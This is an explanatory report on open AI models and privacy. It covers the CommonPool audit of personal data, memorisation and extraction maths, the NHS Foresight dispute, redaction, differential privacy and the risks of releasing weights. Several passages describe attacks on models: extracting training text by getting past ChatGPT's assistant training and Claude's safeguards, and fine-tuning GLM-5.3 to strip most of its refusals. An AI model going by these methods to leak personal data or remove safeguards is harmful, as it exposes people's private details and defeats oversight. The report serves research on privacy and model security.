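Defenders can reply that contributors have their own reasons for taking part. The BigScience volunteers wanted to learn skills, work on new problems, publish research and give something back. Many contributors to open models also do the work as part of a paid job, judging by the number of university and company authors. But their pay comes from their employers, not from the developer that benefits. When a publicly funded university finds faults in a company's model, taxpayers cover part of the company's costs.

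People's willingness to contribute is good evidence that they benefit, but it doesn't show that they get a fair share, which depends partly on the licence. Under a permissive licence, contributors can use the improved model to compete with its developer. Meta restricted what people could do with Llama 2, but could itself use whatever they published. In open-source software, volunteers take part less in projects that one company dominates. They may object to working for the company's benefit, or its staff may leave them less to do.

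## What personal information is in training data, and can it be recovered from a model?

Some people choose to contribute to open models by fine-tuning them or looking for faults, but many more contribute to AI models without knowing it, because developers collect web pages that contain their names, faces and addresses. Publishing the training data exposes these details directly. Even if a developer publishes only the model, someone may be able to extract details that the model has memorised.

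### The CommonPool audit

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audits DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images, for personal information. CommonPool's makers released it in April 2023 for academic research, although its licence also allows commercial use. They found the images through Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, and published links to them, along with a program that downloads them. By the time of the audit, people had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions about 2.2 million times.

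The researchers could not look through all 12.8 billion images, so they downloaded a random 0.1% of them. Software extracted any text in the images and flagged samples that seemed to contain names, identity numbers or other personal details. It often flagged random digits as account numbers, so the researchers checked the flagged samples by hand before counting them.

They found credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, US social security numbers and passports from several countries. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with a caption giving the child's full name and condition. Some photographs also contained the exact coordinates of where they were taken, which cameras can record without the owner noticing.

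The researchers estimated that the whole collection contains about 168,000 résumés of identifiable people, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. A keyword search of their sample produced 3,634 images they could download, of which 805 were legible résumés or cover letters that didn't look fake. For 168 of these, they found a public profile or news article that matched the document in at least three details, such as a job title and a graduation year, and they multiplied that count by 1,000 to get the estimate. The true total is probably higher, since the search missed some résumés and not everyone has a public profile. Some of the documents mentioned a disability or a criminal record, and some included other people's details, such as the birth dates of the applicant's children.

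CommonPool's download program blurs faces to protect people, though users can switch this off. To test the blurring, Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector, made by Amazon, on 100,000 images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the original detector had found none, and the researchers confirmed that 854 of these showed real people. From this they estimated that the program leaves faces unblurred in 100 to 119 million images across the collection. Most of these faces cover less than 400 square pixels and would be hard to recognise, but many others are clear.

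Outsiders don't know whether any company has trained a popular commercial model on CommonPool. But it overlaps heavily with LAION-5B, so similar pictures were probably used to train Stable Diffusion and other widely used models.

### Why "publicly available" doesn't settle the matter

Hong and colleagues use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity to answer developers who might say that all of this was already on the web. Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that fits the norms of the setting in which people shared it, not on whether it is secret.

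To apply the theory, we ask who is sharing the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. Changing any of these can violate someone's privacy. For example, the norms of medicine allow a doctor to tell a specialist about a patient's depression, but not to tell the patient's employer.

A job seeker puts a résumé online so that employers will read it. When a program copies the résumé into a training set, both the recipient and the purpose change. The same happened to a school student whose picture in CommonPool came from a news article about an LGBTQ+ event. The student had given the newspaper an interview and a photo, which isn't the same as agreeing to have the photo used to train an image generator.

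Collecting personal information can also do harm when each piece was already public. Facts scattered across thousands of websites are hard to find, which gives people a protection that lawyers call "practical obscurity". A searchable dataset removes that protection. It can also prevent people from withdrawing what they have posted. One social security number in CommonPool was on a military document posted by a social media account in the holder's name. The dataset's copy came from a different image-hosting site, so deleting the original post would not have removed it. By April 2025, 21.4% of the CommonPool links that researchers tried no longer worked, but the published list still included their captions.

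In Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, an unexpected use of information can be justified if it serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting better than the old practice did. Public figures have a weaker claim to privacy than private people, and about 113,000 of the 12.8 million samples mention celebrities. The theory is less helpful where norms are still forming. For example, someone who posts a résumé today might expect generative AI, which nobody posting one in 2015 could have done.

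A developer can argue that training a model doesn't pass personal information on to anyone, which is a better defence than saying the information was already public. If a model has learned from 100,000 résumés how people usually lay them out, but can't reproduce any of the addresses, the job seekers have lost much less privacy than if the developer had published the résumés. They may still object to their résumés being used, but how much the model exposes them depends on what it has memorised.

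### Measuring memorisation

Researchers test for memorisation by cutting a training passage in two. They give the model the first part and calculate how likely it is to continue with the exact words of the second. If the second part has *k* tokens, and the model gives each correct token a probability *p* after seeing everything before it, the probability of the whole continuation is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ.

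The model has memorised the passage if *P* is far higher than general knowledge of the language and subject would explain. Researchers have to choose a threshold, so studies can report different amounts of memorisation in the same model. Extraction means getting the model to output the passage. If someone samples *n* continuations at random, the chance that at least one is exactly right is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ.

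Suppose the continuation has 50 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9. Then *P* is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a single attempt will almost always fail. But in 500 attempts, the chance of getting the full passage at least once is about 92%. If each token had a probability of 0.2, *P* would be about 10⁻³⁵, and no realistic number of attempts would succeed. A probability of 0.5% for a particular 50-token passage is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, unless the text is a formula or list that anyone could complete.

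Whether a test recovers memorised text also depends on how the model chooses each token, so testers who try only one setting can miss some of it. If the model always picks the most probable token, it will reproduce the passage in this example every time, because each correct token has a 90% probability. But if one correct token has a 40% probability and a wrong one has 50%, this method will always pick the wrong token at that point, while random sampling will sometimes pick the correct one.

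Personal details are often short, which makes them easier to extract once a model has memorised them. If a model gives each of ten tokens a probability of 0.9, it will produce the whole sequence correctly 35% of the time. But most private details appear in the training data only a few times, and Chang and colleagues' experiments on OLMo suggest that models tend to forget text that appears rarely in training. People whose details have been copied by many websites are probably at greater risk. Of the 168 résumés that Hong and colleagues confirmed, 20 appeared more than once on image-hosting sites.

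An attacker also has to recognise which details are real. Language models make up plausible addresses and phone numbers, and a stranger may be unable to tell whether one belongs to anybody. Even a close match with a real document can be a coincidence. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) therefore say in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* that researchers must compare a model's output with its training data before they call it a leak. Outsiders can do this for an open dataset, but for a closed one they usually have to look for another copy of the text.

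People can use a related technique, membership inference, to try to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. This can harm someone even if the model never reproduces the record. For example, if a developer trained a model only on the records of patients at an HIV clinic, learning that a man's record was in the data would reveal that he had been treated there.

### What researchers have extracted

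Early experiments showed that training data could be extracted from a model. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, picked out 1,800 that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 were in the training data. Some contained people's names and contact details. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 training passages from ChatGPT for about $200. ChatGPT had seemed to output very little memorised text until they found a way around its training as an assistant. About 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information.

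In earlier work described by Hong and colleagues, researchers also recovered more than a thousand training images from image generators, some almost identical to the originals.

Cooper, Ahmed and colleagues have since run two studies with books, whose exact text researchers can check. For *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), they moved through each book in small steps, each time giving the model 50 tokens of the real text and calculating the probability that it would produce the next 50. The models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. For some books, Llama models had memorised ten times as much as the researchers' worst-case estimates.

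This test gives the model real text again at every step, so a high score doesn't mean the model could write out the whole book. In a separate test, the team reconstructed a heavily memorised book by giving the model one short piece of the original and letting it continue from its own output.

The second study, *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), tried to extract fourteen books from four hosted models that newer ones have since overtaken. The researchers first checked whether a model would continue a short passage from a book, then repeatedly asked for more. They did not have to bypass any safeguards to get Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 to produce about 77% and 70% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 96% after they bypassed its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced 4% before refusing to continue.

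These figures can't be used to rank the four companies, because the researchers used different settings for each model and tested few books. For most books, the model's output soon diverged from the original, often during the first chapter. A better method might have recovered more, so the results are a loose lower bound. Still, they show that a hosted model can output long passages from books even with safeguards in place. With Gemini, asking for the rest of a book typically cost less than a dollar.

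The book studies are an imperfect guide to the risk for personal information, because a famous novel and quotations from it may appear in the training data many times, while a private person's address may appear once. The studies show how much text a model can store and how unreliable the barriers to extracting it are, but not how many people's details a current model would reveal. For models trained on medical data, Tonekaboni and colleagues say the risk is still "poorly quantified".

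### Publishing data, publishing weights and running a service

A developer can expose people in its training data in three ways:

| | Published dataset | Published weights | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can outsiders get? | Everything in the dataset | What the model memorised, if they can extract it | Memorised text that gets past the filters |
| What limits their attempts? | Nothing | Only their computing power | Prices, rate limits and account bans |
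| Can the developer see the attempts? | No | No | Yes |
| What can the developer do about a leak? | Publish a cleaned version, but old copies remain | Publish a new model, but old copies remain | Add a filter or withdraw the model |

Publishing the dataset is the most serious exposure, because anyone can read the personal information without having to extract it from a model. People can search the data for their own details and ask for them to be removed, but a stalker can search for those details too. Getting them removed may also be difficult. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, one of its makers replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible.

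Publishing the weights exposes less, but it gives an attacker better tools than a hosted service does. In the 50-token example, a user of a chat service might need hundreds of attempts to see the passage once. Someone who has the weights and suspects that a particular passage was in the data can calculate the probability that the model generates it by running the model over the passage once. They can also fine-tune the model, and Hong and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning Stable Diffusion helped reconstruct training images without their original captions. If someone discovers a better extraction method in five years, it will work on every copy of the weights that people have kept.

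A hosted service's limits help against very large numbers of attempts, but not against small ones. Five hundred samples of 50 tokens total 25,000 tokens, which would cost 25 cents at $10 per million tokens. A filter can block passages from a known book because the developer has the text to compare against. A filter that blocks a private address but allows a restaurant's address is harder to build.

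If a developer has already published the training data, publishing the weights adds little privacy risk. It adds more when the data is secret, since the model may then be the only way for outsiders to get that data. Health records and private conversations are the clearest examples of data for which this matters.

### Private conversations and health records

People tell chatbots things they would not post online. Hong and colleagues cite a study that found personal information in users' conversations with ChatGPT. A developer that trains a model on such conversations can't say that the information was already public. Under contextual integrity, revealing it to other users would fairly clearly violate privacy, because someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has not agreed to tell them. Outsiders would also find a leak hard to prove, because they would have no public copy to compare with the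 model's output.

Hospitals usually remove names and other identifiers from patient records before letting anyone train a model on them. Tonekaboni and colleagues explain why this may not be enough to protect patients' privacy. They judge the risk by how much a user must already know about a patient and by what the model then reveals. In one hypothetical case, a user asks a public note-writing tool for an example of a patient of a certain age, at a certain hospital, with certain symptoms. The tool returns a near copy of a real note. The note contains no name, but the patient has posted about the visit on social media, so someone who saw the post could identify the patient.

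In another case from Tonekaboni and colleagues, a hospital doctor writing up one patient accepts a sentence suggested by the model that includes another patient's name and phone number. Keeping the model inside the hospital would stop the public from seeing this but would not prevent the mistake. Both cases are illustrations. They also point out that an ordinary data breach is often an easier way to steal medical records.

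One of the largest projects of this kind involved NHS England, which runs the health service in England. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained a model called Foresight on the records of about 57 million people. Foresight treats a person's medical history as a sequence of events, such as admissions, diagnoses and vaccinations, and predicts the next event much as a language model predicts the next token. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the training data contained more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. *TWICE* (2026), a paper on predicting what will happen to intensive-care patients, mentions another model trained on data from 118 million patients in 310 health systems.

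Foresight's records had no names, but a sequence of dated events can identify someone. Suppose a colleague knows the months in which a woman had a baby, broke her wrist and went into hospital with pneumonia. If each fact is true of one person in 500, and the facts are independent, the expected number of people among 57 million who match all three by chance is 57,000,000 ÷ 500³, or about 0.5. The colleague could probably pick out her record and read the rest of her history.

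To do this, the colleague would need the records themselves. Someone who had only the model could enter the three events and see what it predicted next. The prediction might come from her record or from what usually happens to people like her. To tell the difference, a tester could compare the model's accuracy on patients in the training data with its accuracy on similar patients who were left out.

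NHS England did not publish Foresight or offer it as a public service. The model and the records stay inside a secure computing environment that only approved researchers may use, and nothing leaves without oversight. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but could not see the data or the model. The public cannot query the model, which protects patients from most of the attacks that researchers have used on other models.

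They did not prevent a dispute over whether the researchers should have used the records at all. England's family doctors had supplied some of the data for research on Covid-19, and the team's own slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), noted that it was available only for that purpose. In June 2025 the doctors' professional bodies objected that nobody had told them the data was being used to train an AI model. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the Royal College of General Practitioners, wanted to be sure that the data "isn't being used beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). NHS England told Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, that it would pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review.

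Nobody had shown that Foresight leaked anything. The doctors objected to the change of purpose, which Nissenbaum's theory treats as a privacy problem in itself. The team could argue that predicting health after the pandemic was Covid research. According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, the UK's privacy regulator accepted that argument but found that the researchers had not followed NHS England's rules. medConfidential, which campaigns on patient confidentiality, is very hostile to the project, and the regulator's report does not appear to be public.

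The project was still paused in 2026, according to medConfidential. In a second post, *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential argued that the model itself may contain patient data. The group wants researchers to test such models inside the secure environment and release only what they learn, such as which treatment works best for which patients. In an August 2026 paper quoted by medConfidential, the Foresight researchers wrote that they had trained several versions and run some first tests, but had not yet asked to export the results when NHS England suspended their access. While patients had the protection of a closed system, the public had no results for judging whether the model was any good.

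## Can training data be examined without exposing the people in it?

Keeping records inside a closed system, as NHS England did with Foresight, is one way to protect the people in them. Developers can also remove personal details before publishing a dataset, let people search it without downloading it, or train a model in a way that limits what it memorises. Some of these methods leave auditors almost everything they need, but others protect people by hiding the evidence auditors would look for.

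### Redaction and opt-outs

The simplest way to redact a dataset is to search for personal details that follow a fixed pattern. An email address, for example, has an @ sign followed by a domain name. EPFL and its partners searched Apertus's training data this way for email addresses, bank account numbers and IP addresses (which identify computers on a network), and replaced them with neutral markers. They did not redact mathematics and code, because harmless strings of digits and symbols there often look like personal details.

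Redacting personal information barely hinders auditors, because they can still search the rest of the text. But most personal information has no fixed pattern, so a filter that recognises bank account numbers would miss the sentence "Maria Keller was in hospital with depression in March". Software that looks for names or faces catches more but still misses many, as the unblurred faces in CommonPool show. Hong and colleagues also cite research in which a model memorised some of the personal information that redaction had missed.

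Redaction can make the information it is meant to hide easier to find. CommonPool's makers published the position of every face they detected so that the download program could blur the faces, but anyone who wants to collect them can use the same list.

Opt-outs work only if someone objects, which a website's owner can do by posting a file called robots.txt. The file lists the pages that automated programs should leave alone, but programs can ignore it. CommonPool came from copies of the web made between 2014 and 2022, before many site owners had asked AI developers to stay away. The Apertus team applied later objections to old copies of the web. It checked the largest sites' robots.txt files in January 2025 and, if a site blocked AI crawlers by then, deleted the blocked text from every year back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English data and 4% of the data in other languages. The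 team kept a site's text if it couldn't reach the site's file.

People described on a website often don't own it. A patient named in a local newspaper, for example, can't edit the newspaper's robots.txt file to ask crawlers not to collect the page. Hugging Face linked the CommonPool dataset to a tool that lets people find and remove their own entries, but people first had to know that the dataset existed and might include them.

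### Social Security numbers in RVL-CDIP

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes what thorough redaction involves. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages that researchers use to test software for sorting documents. American tobacco companies disclosed the pages because of lawsuits. They include job applications and personnel files, and 15,956 of the pages contain sensitive details such as birth dates and home addresses. These details include 2,342 US Social Security numbers.

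Larson and Leach tested four automatic detectors on pages that people had already checked. The best found 97% of the pages with a Social Security number and the worst found 70%. None of them could detect seven of the eleven kinds of sensitive information in the study. A team of nine people therefore marked this information by hand. The researchers decided against hiring online workers, partly because this would have shown the information to many more people.

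The researchers then erased each detail and usually replaced it with an invented one of the same kind, in a matching typeface. A false birth date is more useful than a black box to someone testing whether software can find dates on a form. Invented numbers also make any real number the team missed harder to spot, because a reader can't tell which is real. A classifier run on 445 résumés put each one in the same category before and after the change.

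They did the rest of their audit on the redacted pages and found that about 10.5% of the collection's labels were wrong and that 35.2% of the test pages had a near-duplicate among the training pages. This is good evidence that auditors can find serious faults in a dataset without seeing the personal details, at least when those details take up little of the page.

Larson and Leach published the cleaned pages but not the locations or values of what they removed, because the original collection is still online and an identity thief could use a precise list to find the right pages. Outsiders therefore can't check the count of 2,342 without repeating much of the work. The researchers judged that the benefit of cleaning the data outweighed the harm of describing the problem, though "with less confidence than we would like".

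Withholding the list makes misuse harder but probably doesn't prevent it, because someone with both versions could compare them and look for the changes. LAION hid its removals among millions of others, whereas Larson and Leach altered only the 4% of pages that contained sensitive details.

Hong and colleagues had to protect people in the examples they printed from CommonPool. They reworded captions, added false details, and made sure that a search for the published text didn't lead back to the original.

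### Search tools, secure access and descriptions

A developer can keep a dataset on its own machines and let outsiders search it. OLMoTrace searches trillions of tokens for exact phrases in seconds. A more restrictive tool could return only the number of matches, or a few words around each one. An author could then check for her novel, and a researcher for a test question, without reading anyone else's text.

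Search only works for people who know what to look for, so someone who doesn't suspect that a dataset contains photographs of hospital patients won't find them this way. A search for exact phrases also misses reworded test questions like those Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's data.

LAION-5B's makers offered a search tool so that people could find their own pictures in the dataset, but Hong and colleagues point out that others could use it to gather information about those people. Blocking searches for names would also stop the people named from checking. Even a tool that shows only the number of matches can reveal that someone's name appears next to the name of a clinic.

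In a secure computing environment like the one that held Foresight, approved researchers run their own programs on the full dataset. They can do almost everything they could with a public dataset, including searching by meaning and comparing images with the fingerprints of known abuse material. Staff check the results before they leave the environment, but may miss some that identify a person, such as a table showing one patient with a rare disease in a small village.

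The greater weakness is that the owner controls who has access. A company could turn away a critic, or suspend researchers halfway through their work, as NHS England did. Nobody else could repeat an approved researcher's work without the company's permission.

However auditors examine the data, they also need to know that it is the data the developer trained on. When training starts, the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset, a short string that would change if anyone edited the files. An auditor could later use it to confirm that the files are unchanged. This wouldn't prove that the developer trained the model on those files and no others.

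A developer that won't give access to its training data can publish a description of it, and the EU's AI Act now requires a summary. A good description can list the main sources, each language's share and the filters applied without exposing anyone. But readers can't verify it, and general statements leave out a lot. CommonPool's documentation openly described the dataset as "highly likely" to contain sensitive data, but readers couldn't tell from this that it included passports and more than 100,000 résumés.

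### Openly licensed data

Developers can avoid one obstacle to publishing training data, copyright, by using only text that anyone may copy. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including old books, research papers, government documents and code. People often repost other people's work under a false licence, so the team left out sources where it couldn't be confident the copyright holder had chosen the licence. For ordinary web pages, it searched for Creative Commons licences and then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand.

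The team trained two models with 7 billion parameters to test the quality of the data. One, trained on a trillion tokens, beat models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the benchmarks. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 times as much data, did better than it on most benchmarks. Openly licensed text can evidently produce a competent small model, but the experiment doesn't show that there is enough of it for a frontier model.

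Anyone can download the Common Pile, so auditors can examine all of it. But a copyright holder can permit copying without the consent of the people the text describes. The collection includes millions of pages of American court decisions, and all the discussions since 2004 on the public chat channels of Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. Before training, Kandpal and colleagues replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. The names of people in court cases remain, along with whatever the judges wrote about them, which can include personal details of a divorce.

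### Differential privacy

A developer can also change how it trains a model so that the finished model reveals less about its data. This is most useful when the developer wants to publish the weights but not the data.

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result. Suppose a developer could train on a dataset *D* or on *D′*, which is the same except that one record is blank. Training involves chance, so each dataset could produce many different models. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set *S* of possible models,

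Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ,

and the same is true with *D* and *D′* swapped.

ε measures how much difference one record can make, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are zero, the record makes no difference. If ε is 2, no outcome can be more than e², or about 7.4, times as likely with the record as without it, leaving δ aside. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain passage was in the training data can't justifiably raise that estimate above about 7% by studying the model, whatever method they use. Someone who starts at 50% can reach at most about 88%.

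To train a model with differential privacy, the developer calculates how each example would change the weights and shrinks any change that exceeds a set limit. It then adds together the changes from a large batch of examples and adds random noise, which hides the effect of any single example. Google used this method to train VaultGemma, an open-weight model with a billion parameters, on batches of about 518,000 passages (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). Batches that large keep the noise from obscuring what the passages have in common.

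*VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* describes a language model trained with a differential privacy guarantee of ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The researchers also gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and found no case where it had memorised the next 50. Every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised some.

VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee applies to a passage of 1,024 tokens, not to a person, and it treats repeated passages as separate. Some documents could appear in the training data up to seven times. For seven copies of a passage, the general bound rises to ε = 14, which provides almost no protection because it allows the probability of a given output to differ by a factor of about 1.2 million depending on whether the copies were included. The guarantee is therefore weakest for people whose details appear on many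 websites, who are already at greater risk.

Differential privacy also makes models considerably worse. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 39.8%. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, VaultGemma scored 51.8% and Gemma 3 scored 71.3%. Sinha and colleagues say VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

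*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained with differential privacy also make more false statements. The researchers asked models to write encyclopaedia articles about scientific topics and used software to check each claim against Wikipedia. On average, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. VaultGemma did no better than a 2019 version of GPT-2, which was released before any of those Wikipedia articles existed.

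In another experiment, the same researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts. When ε was 13 or lower, the model learned none of them, even those it had seen 900 times. This isn't a general threshold, since the experiment was tiny and VaultGemma learned some facts at a much lower ε from its enormous dataset. But the noise makes any fact that is rare in the data hard to learn, whether it's a private address or the name of a small country's capital.

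### Goldfish training and FlexOlmo

*Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024) introduced a method that needs less computation, which the Apertus team used. A model normally learns to predict every token in a passage. Goldfish training leaves out a small share of the tokens, always the same ones when a passage repeats, so the model never learns to predict them from that passage. If it starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess the missing tokens, and a wrong guess can lead the output away from the original.

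For Apertus, the gaps made up about 2% of the training tokens. To test the method, EPFL and its partners added passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books, to the training data. They report that the method prevented the model from reproducing these passages word for word, even when they appeared 128 times in training. Goldfish training can therefore work for repeated text, where differential privacy is weak, but it comes with no guarantee.

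Leaving gaps in the text probably works better for books than for personal details. If 2% of tokens are gaps, placed at random, a 50-token passage contains one on average, but a ten-token phone number has an 82% chance of containing none.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for organisations to help train a model without handing over their data. Ai2 first trains a model on public data. Each data owner then takes a copy, trains an extra module on its private data while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and sends back only the module. The combined model can use different modules for different tokens. If an owner withdraws, Ai2 can remove its module, which also removes the influence of its data. Anyone who had already downloaded the full model would still have the module.

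Shi and colleagues tried this with seven datasets that stood in for private ones, including news articles and Reddit posts. Adding the modules raised the average score across 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. An auditor can switch a module off to see what its data contributes. Without the news module, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks. This test shows how a dataset affects the model, but not whether the dataset contains medical records or stolen books.

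The modules can also leak training data. Shi and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents from one owner's data, with ten attempts at each, and it reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly. A model that was not trained on the data reproduced 0.1%, because some text is easy to predict. They advise owners of sensitive data to train their modules with differential privacy, which would have the drawbacks seen in VaultGemma.

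### Testing for data that a developer won't disclose

Outsiders can try to find out what is in a secret dataset by testing the model for traces of it. This is called membership inference, and it usually relies on models' tendency to give higher probabilities to text they were trained on. But models also give high probabilities to clichés and to anything that resembles their training data, so a tester needs similar text that the model can't have seen for comparison. Text written after the model was trained is an obvious choice, but its subjects and style may differ, and the test may then detect how old a text is rather than whether the model was trained on it.

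False alarms are another problem. Suppose a test correctly flags half of the documents that were in the training data and wrongly flags 1% of those that weren't. If a tester runs it on 10,000 documents, 100 of which were in the training data, it will flag about 50 correctly and 99 wrongly, so about two-thirds of the flagged documents would not have been in the training data.

An author can get better evidence that a model was trained on her work by preparing in advance. Suppose she writes 1,000 random sentences, publishes one chosen at random on her website and keeps the rest secret. A later model that wasn't trained on the published sentence would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it a higher probability than all the others. She would need access to the model's probabilities, and the test works only if the model has memorized the sentence. She would learn very little from a negative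 result, because the developer may have used her website without the model memorizing that sentence.

Other tests check whether a model was trained on a particular dataset as a whole. *idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues, 2026) uses accidental associations in the data. For example, the word "Monday" might appear mostly in the sad messages in a dataset, and a model trained on them to recognise emotions would pick up the association. The tester trains a second model on the suspected dataset alone and compares the two models' associations. On average, this worked better than four earlier methods, three based on a model's outputs and one based on its internal workings.

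However, the tester needs the model's weights and a copy of the suspected dataset. The researchers tried the method only on models that sort text into a few categories, trained on small mixtures of known datasets. It may not work on a general language model trained on trillions of tokens.

Differential privacy blocks membership inference by design, because it limits what anyone can learn about whether a record was used in training. It would protect a patient from this kind of inference, but it would also stop the writer of a short article from proving that a developer had trained on the article.

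### Data-protection law

Privacy laws differ on whether they protect scraped data. According to Hong and colleagues, the laws of California and Oregon exempt publicly available information, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers essentially all personal data. A developer that publishes a scraped dataset may therefore have duties in Europe that it doesn't have in the United States.

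European regulators have also disagreed about whether a model itself contains personal data. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) notes that the Hamburg and Danish authorities thought it didn't, because the weights record statistical relationships between tokens. It also gives the opposing view that the law should cover a model unless its developer can reliably rule out identifying people from it. The disagreement matters because people can ask for their personal data to be erased, and one person's details are very hard to find and erase in a model's weights.

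The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining the data through queries, is insignificant, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators decide case by case, so extraction tests and guarantees like VaultGemma's could serve as evidence. A developer that publishes its model's weights will probably find the standard harder to meet, because attackers can do more with them.

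In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about coded survey responses, that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each can identify the people in it. By that reasoning, a model's weights might count as personal data for a company able to extract people's details from them, but not for a school that only runs the model. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar principle into the GDPR. It also proposed confirming that developers may rely on their "legitimate interests" to train AI on personal data.

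### Which questions each method can answer

| Method | Were test questions in the data? | Does the data contain illegal or private material? | Who can check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted public dataset | Yes | Yes, apart from what the developer removed | Anyone |
| Openly licensed public dataset | Yes | Yes | Anyone |
| Search tool | Exact copies only | Only if someone thinks to search for it | Anyone allowed to use the tool |
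| Secure environment | Yes, including reworded ones | Yes | Approved researchers |
| Published description | Only if the developer has looked | Only in general terms | Nobody outside the company |
| Membership test | Sometimes | No | People who already have the suspected text |

Differential privacy and Goldfish training help answer how much the model could reveal about a particular passage, but they don't answer either of these questions about the data. Outsiders can test Goldfish training only by trying to extract text, and a better attack might succeed later. The guarantee from differential privacy also covers attacks not yet invented, but outsiders have to trust that the developer followed the procedure.

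## What harm does releasing the weights make possible?

A published model can reveal things about the people in its training data. It can also help its users harm people outside that data, for instance by breaking into their computers. People misuse closed models too, but a developer that keeps the weights can look for misuse and respond to it.

### What a developer can no longer do

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses its filters, its view of how people use the model and its power to ban accounts, as the UK AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It also can't recall the copies. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, calls this the lack of a "kill switch", although he opposes a ban on open-weight models.

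A downloaded copy still has its trained refusals, because they are part of the weights, but a little extra training or editing removes most of them. Researchers at Anthropic tried this on GLM-5.3, the successor to the Z.ai model that Hugging Face used to investigate its intrusion. The share of harmful requests it refused fell from more than 90% to about 3% on one standard test and 12% on another, with almost no loss of ability (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Their first attempt cost about $4,400 in computing time, while another estimate is about $1,200 (Vonk, 2026, *Open weights, no brakes*). Most attackers wouldn't have to pay for this, because other people posted copies without the refusals within days of the release.

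A model can become more dangerous after its release. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* cites Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, as saying that much of the danger lies in the "harness", the software that lets a model run code and use files. If someone writes a better harness next year, it will work with copies downloaded this year, and safety tests done before release can't cover tools that don't exist yet.

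Hardware is still an obstacle for some attackers, but smaller models need less of it. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Attackers can also rent or steal computing power.

### The tests of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, after training it to find software flaws through practice in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so capable that it gave selected security partners access first and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use and alter the model for almost any purpose.

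Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders. In one test, ExploitBench, a model tries to write programs, called exploits, that take advantage of known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On a second test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of attempts, Mythos Preview in 6%, and GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, in none.

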